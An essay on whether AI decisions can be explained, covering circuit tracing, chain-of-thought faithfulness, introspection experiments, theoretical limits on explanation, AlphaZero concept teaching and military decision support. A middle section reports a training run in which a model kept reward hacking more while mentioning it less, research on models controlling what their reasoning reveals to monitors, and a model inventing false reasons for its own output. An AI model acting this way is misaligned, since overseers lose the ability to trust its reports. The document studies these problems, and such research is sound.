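*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes in detail the method that produced the evidence about addition. The network is hard to read directly because many neurons, the units that hold its intermediate numbers, take part in every calculation. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons using units that are easier to interpret, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers work out what each one represents by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to numbers that end in 6.

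For a particular prompt, researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph, which they simplify by grouping similar features and removing weak links. Finally, they suppress or strengthen some of the diagram's features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

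The last step, intervening on the original model, matters because the second network is itself a post-hoc explanation and could be as misleading as a saliency map that outlines a bird for a network with random weights. If suppressing the "ends in 6" feature in the original model changes the last digit of the sum, the feature helped determine that digit.

The method leaves a lot out. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their imitation of an 18-layer model on its own, its top prediction for the next fragment of text matched the original's only about half the time. They can make the two agree exactly on a given prompt by adding a correction, but nobody has interpreted the numbers in that correction. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, so it can't explain why the model relied on one report in a file and ignored another, which may be the analyst's main question.

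*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, said that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. It took a few hours of human effort to understand what the method showed for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an intelligence file may run to thousands.

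The trace is good evidence that the network used rough sizes and last digits. It is weaker evidence that nothing resembling carrying took place, because that could have happened in the part of the computation that nobody could read. For the same reason, a trace might reveal that a superior's note influenced an assessment, but a trace that showed no influence would not rule it out.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning text

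Trying to fix these problems by training models to write better reasoning can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Reward hacking means passing the automatic check on a task without properly doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases.

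A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In this run, according to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

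Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first one. The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, because models often take more of them as training goes on. Still, anyone who judged the first run by its reasoning text would have concluded that the model was improving.

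Public agencies could unintentionally create the same pressure. Suppose a ministry rejects any product whose reasoning text mentions an applicant's nationality. A supplier could comply by removing nationality's influence on the output or by training the model not to mention it, and the second is much easier. The ministry would do better to test whether changing the nationality changes the output than to reject products for what their reasoning text mentions.

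Even without such a penalty, chains of thought may become less revealing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can work out without writing anything down, and how well they can control what their reasoning text shows. Models that predict text better before any further training also tend to solve problems better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over the reasoning text. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most advanced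 models.

### Training models to report on themselves

Other research gives more reason for optimism. It starts from the hypothesis that, with the right prompting or training, a language model can report things about its own workings that an outsider could not reliably infer from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis.

One way to test this is to compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were better than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, such as predicting a property of a short reply, but not on more complex ones.

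*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used existing interpretability tools to work out the answers to questions about models' internals, then trained models to give those answers. The questions covered what activates a given feature, what would happen if someone altered an internal value, and how much a particular part of the input affected the output. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds, and they generally explained themselves better than other models could explain them.

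The last kind of question is close to the analyst's question of whether the answer would have been different without the superior's note. A model trained to answer it correctly would be much better than one trained only to sound convincing. But the training can't be better than the tools that supplied the answers, and a question about a long intelligence file is much harder than those in the experiments.

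*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that results like these are not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. A model already represents information in its own internal format, while another model first has to learn to translate it, so we should expect the first model to have an advantage. This seems a good objection to calling the results introspection, but it matters less to someone who only needs a correct report. An official needs to know how often the reports are right in cases like the one at hand.

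Other research tests models with no special training in reporting on themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a technique called concept injection. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on text in capital letters and on the same text in lower case, and used the difference as a pattern for "all caps". They added this pattern to the model's activity while it processed an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might be injecting thoughts and asked whether it noticed any.

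With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. The researchers also ran control trials without an injection, because a model that always reports a thought would otherwise seem able to detect injections. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model was told that half of its trials would be controls.

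Even a correct report could include invented detail. Claude described the all-caps pattern as "overly intense", and the researchers suspect that this description came from the wording of the prompt rather than from anything inside the network. In a different experiment, they inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense and asked whether the model had meant to write it. It usually called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the network's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional and would make up a reason for it. Its answer evidently depended on its internal state, so it had some real access to that state, but it still gave a false account of why the word was there.

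In a simpler test, Song, Lederman and colleagues (*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, 2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each fragment of text. The models showed no special access to their own temperature, judging it no better than they judged that of other models. Song and colleagues argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than what a third party could work out with the same amount of computing or less. This standard is useful for a public agency, which gains little by asking a model about itself if an auditor can find out more by reading the model's outputs.

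*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the evidence on privileged access is mixed. The positive results show that models can accurately report at least some of their internal states, but none shows that a model's ordinary explanation of a recommendation is accurate.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers began building substitutes for single neurons, such as features, because the neurons seemed too confusing to study. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

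Two pieces of work from late 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata split each neuron's activity into a positive half and a negative half and studied them separately. In Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model by its most generous measure.

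*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

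If these findings hold up, researchers could trace the original network without using an imitation that is wrong half the time. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of the evidence about addition.

Even if we knew what each neuron does, the number of neurons involved would still be a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that only a small share of neurons matters for any one fragment of text. In the model they tested, keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer made its predictions only 2.9% worse, according to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. But a one-page assessment has hundreds of fragments, and each would still involve 320 neurons in every layer.

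The reply by inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per fragment as the smallest. This suggests that a readable account of a large model's answer would have to omit or group most of what happened. Despite the reply's title, the result does not contradict Cammarata's claim about what single neurons do.

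Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on uses that could help safety work within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its text and finding the causes of particular incidents. A government investigating a serious error could use such help if the developer cooperated, but an analyst with a question about one warehouse is unlikely to get it.

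### What an official may infer from a model's stated reasons

The analyst can treat each stated reason as a claim about the warehouse. Suppose the model writes that lorries arrive only at night and that an intercepted call mentions shells. The analyst can check these claims against the movement records and the call. If both are true and strong enough, they justify the assessment, whether or not they produced the model's answer. If the call does not exist, the analyst learns that the evidence is weaker and that the model's account is unreliable.

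Inferring anything from what the model leaves out is much riskier. Suppose that superiors' notes change the model's answer in 20% of such files, and that the model never reports being influenced by a note that had no effect. The table uses disclosure rates from the hint experiments to show how likely it is that a note changed the answer even though the analyst finds no mention of its influence in the model's text.

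| Text the analyst reads | Disclosure rate | Chance that the note changed the answer, given no mention |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 25% | 16% |
| Final answer only, 12 models (2026) | 33% | 14% |
| Chain of thought and final answer, same 12 models | 88% | 3% |

In the first two rows, the model's silence barely changes the starting figure of 20%. In the third it is quite informative, so access to the chain of thought is worth asking for when an agency buys a system. But 88% is an average over six kinds of hint, and Young's results suggest that models disclose a hint less often when it is the opinion of someone in authority. The agency's own model may also behave differently. Before relying on the chain of thought, the agency could test this by planting known hints in old files and counting how often the model mentions them.

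An admission deserves more weight. If the chain of thought includes an admission that the superior's view decided the answer, the analyst should discount that answer at once, because it adds little to what the superior already believed. The admission could also be wrong, but ignoring it would be hard to defend.

The analyst can test whether the note mattered by removing it and running the model again several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. If the answer is usually yes with the note and no without it, the note made the difference, regardless of the model's explanation. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it works only for influences that someone thinks to test.

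The agency should keep the original file, the model version, the chain of thought and the answer for any later investigation. If a tribunal instead asks the model a year later why it misidentified the warehouse as a depot, it will get new text, possibly from a different version of the model. That text might help the tribunal find evidence worth checking, but the tribunal should not treat it as testimony about how the model reached its answer.

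## Can any explanation capture everything a model does?

A reliable test of whether a superior's note changed one answer would still describe very little of a model's behaviour. A complete explanation has to let someone work out the model's output for every possible input, and simple counting shows how demanding this requirement is.

Suppose a benefits agency's model takes twenty yes/no facts about a claimant and outputs yes or no. The facts can combine in 2^20 (1,048,576) ways. A decision rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules.

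The agency wants to describe its rule in 300 words, using a vocabulary of 4,096. Picking one word from that vocabulary takes 12 yes/no choices, or 12 bits, so 300 words carry 3,600 bits and there are 2^3,600 possible texts. Even if each text described a different rule, they would cover only a tiny share of the possible rules. Better writing can't raise this limit, because the count already includes every possible text. To have a text for every rule, the agency would need to allow about 87,400 words, roughly the length of a novel. With thirty facts instead of twenty, it would need 89 million.

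Allowing the description to be approximate barely helps. Any given text agrees with a randomly chosen rule in about half the cases, and there are too few 300-word texts for one of them to do much better by luck. For nearly all of the rules, no 300-word text gives the right decision in more than 54% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

These figures greatly overstate the problem for real models. Nearly all of the possible rules are like a million separate coin tosses, one for each case. No agency would want to use such a rule, and nobody could train a model to follow it, because past cases would not help predict new ones. Training works because the world has structure, and a model that has learned some of it is easier to describe. "Refuse if at least three of the twenty warning signs are present" takes a dozen words and settles all 1,048,576 cases. A small neural network also compresses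 the decisions. With 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, it takes up 16,000 bits plus a short program to run it, while a table of every decision takes up more than a million bits.

### The complexity gap

Kolmogorov complexity measures how far something can be compressed. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the characters 01 repeated a million times, which one line of code can print even though the output is two million characters long. A list of two million coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself.

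The choice of programming language changes the complexity by no more than a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator from one language to another. A bigger difficulty is that no general procedure can find the shortest program. Failing to find a short description of a model therefore does not show that its complexity is high, though finding one does show that it is low.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove a "complexity gap" theorem. Rao treats an explanation g as a simpler model that imitates the original model f. Their complexities are K(g) and K(f). If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g give different outputs on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and the program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

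Unlike the theorems about Shapley values and other attribution methods, this result covers explanations of any form. It is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree in at least one case. Suppose the agency's model refuses claimants with at least three warning signs, except for 300 strange combinations left over from training. An explanation that leaves out the exceptions would be wrong in about 0.03% of possible cases. Those errors matter a great deal if real claimants have any of the 300 combinations, but not otherwise, and the agency can't use the theorem to find out whether any will.

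Rao also proves that an explanation of a given length can do at least as well near one case as across all cases. This is somewhat reassuring for an official who has to explain a single case, but the explanation might still be poor.

Rao also concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error at once, and that some proposals implicitly demand the impossible. A law that required complete explanations would make such a demand. The civil rules described earlier, including the EU court's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case, require much less.

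### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Rao's theorem takes no account of whether the model is any good. Suzuki and Wang add this, and prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation short enough to read, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that someone could calculate from the explanation how likely the model is to give each possible output. Their main result, for an input x and an output y, is:

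−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y for input x. If y is the right output, a good model gives it a high probability, which makes the first term small. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits used for a character, so L|e| is roughly the explanation's length in bits. The next term is a small correction. C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, represents the complexity of the environment. The constant c does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

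The proof uses the explanation as a codebook. Anyone who knows the probability of every output can give likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so that the code for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y, so they amount to a program that produces it, and their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

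Suppose the right output is a detailed technical drawing, and the shortest program that produces it from the request is a million bits long. Suppose also that a model gives that exact drawing a probability of 2^−200,000, which is tiny but far better than chance for a file of that size. The explanation for this one input must then contain about 800,000 bits, or about 114,000 characters at 7 bits each, which is the length of a short book.

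Many decision-support systems output only a yes or a no, and for these the inequality sets almost no minimum length for an explanation. A program can ignore the input and print "yes" or "no", so C(y|x) never exceeds a constant, however complicated the model is. "The model outputs yes with probability 0.97" would count as a completely faithful explanation for that input, although it gives the claimant no reason for the decision. The same problem arises with a label such as "launcher" or a risk score from one to ten. A program can always contain the whole output and print it, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, which means about a page at most for a one-page assessment.

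Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count a network's internal numbers as part of its output. Explaining even a yes/no decision can then require a long account, but only if somebody wants all those numbers explained. The full list of an agency's decisions in 1,048,576 cases can also be complex even though each decision is simple, as in the counting example.

The inequality matters most when the input nearly determines the right output but no short program can produce it. Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable replies. Even an excellent model has to spread its probability among them, so the first term may account for most of the complexity and leave little for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang argue that this isn't always so, but their proof uses an artificial case with a single complicated right answer. They also accept that nobody can realistically calculate how complex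 a real environment is. Their evidence that language is complex enough is that programs wrote poor text until developers built very large models.

A complete explanation of a large language model would probably be too long for anyone to read. It would let a person work out the model's answer to every question, so it would have to contain, in some form, every capital city, chemical formula and line of verse that the model can recite.

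A network's weights and the code that runs it are a complete explanation, but nobody could read it. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small for 2026, has 28 billion bits even at four bits per weight. Reading them would take about seven years, and the reader would still have to do the arithmetic that produces the model's output.

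### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a bolder claim. He argues that readable rules can't capture the valuable abilities of large language models (LLMs), and that those abilities are valuable for the same reason. His argument compares language models with expert systems, the leading kind of AI in the 1980s. Developers built these by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into rules of the form "if this, then that". The argument runs as follows:

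1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts step 2.

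Step 4 is true of the expert systems people built. Specialists could not state much of what they knew, and developers could write only so many rules by hand. But step 3 uses "expert system" for any readable set of rules, including sets nobody has written. A set of rules that completely described a language model would, by definition, give every answer the model gives, so it would be as capable as the model. The failures of the 1980s are good evidence that interviewing specialists does not produce such rules, but they don't show that no such rules exist.

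A machine can also use written knowledge to outperform the people who wrote it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports that early chess engines relied on human knowledge, and that engines have played at a superhuman level since IBM's Deep Blue faced Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. The engines' programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, but a computer could apply the knowledge they wrote down to millions of positions.

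The argument also depends on what "human-readable" means. If it means that a person can read each rule separately, then a language model already has a complete set of readable rules. They would be billions of lines of arithmetic such as "multiply this number by 0.3 and add it to that one". Together they would be as capable as the model, so step 4 would be false of them. If it means that a person can take in the whole set, then Cheng is probably right that no such set exists for a large model, but the reason is the length of the description, not how expert systems turned out. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every branch of an expert's skill, and says only that writing one is impossible in practice.

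Even a sound version of the argument would show only that any readable set of rules misses some of a model's abilities, not that it misses the valuable ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) offers evidence against the stronger claim that the valuable abilities are the ones that can't be explained. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, yet researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network, and those concepts are not a worthless part of its ability.

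A large network is hard to put into words because it has so many numbers and they depend so much on one another. Cheng instead attributes the limit to what he calls representation mismatch. He argues that a network works with continuous quantities while language consists of separate words, so describing a network in words always loses something. This can't be quite right, because a network running on a computer is not continuous. Its weights are numbers with a fixed number of digits, and a file records them exactly. Continuous things aren't always hard to describe either, since the short formula x² + y² = 1 describes a circle completely.

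### Gödel's theorem and programs that print themselves

Cheng also considers whether a language model could explain itself. He rules this out based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which he takes to show that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself.

Gödel's theorem is about proof. It shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, checkable by a machine, and strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Such a system can still describe itself, and Gödel's proof relies on this. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a system about numbers could also make statements about its own proofs.

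Programs can describe themselves completely. This line of Python prints an exact copy of itself:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with one gap. The program fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that in any general-purpose programming language, one can write programs that use their own complete code.

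Printing code does not require understanding it, so none of this means that a language model can explain itself well. The hint experiments gave good reasons to doubt that it can. But they are evidence about particular models and how developers trained them, and better training might change the result, whereas it could not overcome a logical limit.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a related logical limit by showing that no method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, such as ever printing a certain word. This limit applies to outside observers as well as to the program itself, but a particular program may still be easy to analyse. For a language model with a maximum length of prompt and reply, someone could in principle settle the question by trying every prompt. There are far too many prompts to do this in practice, so the obstacle is again size.

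Cheng objects that if a larger system explained a smaller one, somebody would then have to explain the larger system, and so on forever. But people don't need to explain the larger system if they can check its claims. Suppose its explanation is that a certain group of neurons supplies the last digit of a sum. Researchers can suppress those neurons in the smaller model and see whether the digit changes, without knowing how the larger system produced the explanation.

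### Knowing more than we can tell

Cheng's idea is much older than language models. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". This kind of knowledge is now called tacit knowledge. One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out someone they know from a crowd of thousands but can't say which features they use to do it.

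Cheng takes a similar case from the Zhuangzi, a Chinese classic some 2,300 years old. Cook Ding skilfully carves an ox, and each cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on his blade, the gap between the bones and much else, all at once. An apprentice learns this by practising while a master points out wrong cuts. Cheng compares this to training a network, which also corrects errors repeatedly without anyone stating a rule.

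The comparison is a good one, but it combines two claims: that Cook Ding can't put his skill into words, and that nobody can. The first could be true without the second, since someone else might be able to describe his skill, perhaps with the help of a high-speed camera. Polanyi himself noted that witnesses could communicate the faces they remembered when police gave them something better than words, a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from.

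Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes two senses in which a model's knowledge could be tacit. She builds on the philosopher Martin Davies, who holds that a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule isn't written anywhere in it but some internal structure works the way the rule describes and guides the system's behaviour. Such knowledge could be tacit because reading it off takes special tools and a lot of interpretation or, in a stronger sense, because the structure has no meaningful description even in principle.

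Cheng's conclusion depends on the stronger sense, but much of the evidence from language models fits the weaker one. Budding discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who found the part of a network that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and changed it to link the tower to Berlin. Afterwards the model answered as if the tower stood in Berlin, and mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. No line of code had stated where the tower was, but the researchers still found the fact, described it in one sentence and edited it. A single fact is an easy case, though, and success with it doesn't show that everything in a network has such a description.

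### Grant's march and move 37

Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command, apply a similar idea to war in *Alien Oracles* (2025). They assume that advanced AI will make far better strategic judgements than people in certain complex fields, and that the more creative a judgement is, the less a commander will understand it at first. They also assume that nobody will be able to convey the full reasoning behind it in the time a decision allows. They conclude that commanders will have to follow plans they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who follows such plans. They look for a remedy in cross-checks between separately built systems.

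Their historical parallel is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant planned to march deep into enemy territory, leave his supply lines behind and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

This case is weak evidence for a link between originality and incomprehensibility. Grant's plan fits into one sentence, and Sherman fully understood it but didn't believe it would work. More facts about food in the countryside or the enemy's positions might have persuaded him, but a full account of Grant's brain would not have.

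Move 37 is a better example for Hill and Blair's purposes. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though players normally make that kind of move closer to the edge. Hill and Blair recall that Go masters at first dismissed the move as a mistake. It proved strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

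The move surprised people because it broke with convention, but an unconventional move can still have an explanation. Once players could see how the game developed, they could study what the stone did there. Hill and Blair claim only that creative judgements are hard to comprehend immediately, which is plausible. This difficulty matters much more to a commander with ninety seconds to study a plan than to a staff with a week.

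The example also suffers from hindsight, because people remember the strange moves that worked. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the same match after Lee found an unexpected move, and some of its replies, which also looked bizarre to commentators, were mistakes. An observer could not have told the good moves from the bad ones by their strangeness alone. In Go, the result soon shows whether a move was good, and a program can play millions of practice games under the exact rules. A commander can't practise on millions of real wars, and a simulated enemy may behave differently from the real one. The premise that AI will have superhuman strategic judgement in war therefore needs evidence that victories in board games can't provide.

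### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a superhuman system's best ideas were beyond human understanding, experts should be unable to learn them. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

The researchers first had to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its preferred line of play with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

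They then checked whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that disagreed with the final one about the best move in at least 80% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because the patterns fitted AlphaZero's games no better than human ones.

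Each grandmaster worked through three or four of the surviving concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
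|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is about right. The study had only four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other puzzles. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned simply to look for odd moves, although grandmasters do that anyway. Since the selection process kept only concepts that another program could learn, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

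The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Cook Ding's apprentice would, without being given a rule or even a name for any concept. The method produces no written description, and the researchers doubt that existing words would fit a new idea. The study gives Cheng some support, because it shows that people can pass on valuable knowledge without putting it into rules. It also counts against the idea that such knowledge must stay alien to us.

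Single moves were easier to explain than the concepts behind them. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could advance to attack it, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king and lets White later give up the queen for lesser pieces and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose. A strong player can check all this on a board without knowing anything about AlphaZero's network.

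### Reasons for one decision

The benefits model illustrates the same difference with numbers. Suppose one of the twenty facts is whether the claimant lives in the country, and the model refuses everyone who does not. If a claimant lives abroad, that fact determines the output, whatever the other nineteen are. This explanation is exact for the 524,288 cases in which the claimant lives abroad. It doesn't describe the other half of the cases, but this claimant's case isn't in that half. A computer could check the explanation by running the model on all 524,288 cases it covers.

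Even a rule with no structure allows a short explanation of any single output. If the rule uses twenty facts about a claimant, describing all of it may take as many words as a novel, but explaining one decision takes at most twenty statements of fact. Typically, the explanation must list about 17 of them before the other three stop affecting the outcome. It would be faithful and short, but no tribunal would accept it as a reason, because claimants would learn only that people like them in those 17 respects are refused.

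The residence explanation is better because it also points to something outside the model. The law may limit the benefit to residents, and the claimant can produce a lease to show that the record is wrong. These grounds would justify or undermine the refusal even if the agency had no model.

For a network that classifies images, it is much harder to be sure which part of the input was enough to produce the output. No computer can try every picture that contains the same patch of camouflage netting, so an analyst who thinks the netting alone produced the label "launcher" can test that belief but not prove it. The analyst can still use another sensor to check whether a launcher is there.

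The same goes for an original plan. If software proposed a march like Grant's, the staff could work out how long the army could feed itself from the countryside, where it could cross the river, and whether the two enemy forces could combine in time to trap it. They might misjudge one of these and reject a brilliant plan, as Sherman nearly did. But if the plan's only support is that the software ranked it first, even a complete explanation of the software would not show whether the army would have enough food.

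## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system made the opposite mistake and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that they followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

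Psychologists call the Patriot crews' mistake automation bias, which means trusting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, trusting the advice too little, is called algorithm aversion. An explanation that only increased people's trust in the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot crews even more likely to fire.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

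To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need cases in which they know whether the advice was right. They might give analysts 100 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, then count how many of each the analysts accept.

| What the analysts see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 40 | 120 |
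| With a persuasive explanation | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| With a useful explanation | 80 | 30 | 150 |

The persuasive explanation leads the analysts to accept 20 more right recommendations and 20 more wrong ones, so they make the same number of correct decisions as before. They would probably report trusting the system more, and the explanation might look like a success in a user satisfaction survey.

A persuasive explanation looks better when the system is usually right. If 180 of the 200 recommendations were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, correct decisions would rise from 120 to 152. But an order to accept more recommendations would have achieved the same. The analysts would be no better at spotting wrong recommendations and would accept 12 of them instead of 8. If the recommendations are for air strikes, those four extra mistakes may matter more than the overall improvement.

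From the start, DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to enable users to understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Most teams built explanation methods, but one used psychological theories of explanation to help design the evaluation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, report that the developers assessed how far their explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. Measuring these separately was sensible because the persuasive explanation in the table would have raised trust without improving performance.

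### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, tested an explanation feature in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting, and participants decided whether to approve strikes recommended by either the system or human analysts.

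Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a law scholar and one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if it would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap, though Shereshevsky's summary does not include the gap's original size. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes the added details as "explainable AI" features and reports that they also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

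The details seem to have been evidence about the target rather than an account of the model's calculation. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, said the second experiment's scenarios showed three points of source data. If so, the feature had little in common with a saliency map or a list of Shapley values, and was closer to telling the commander in the earlier example about an intercepted order to fire from the yard. Participants who thought a strike was better supported after seeing such evidence were responding to possible reasons to strike, which they could do without learning anything about the model.

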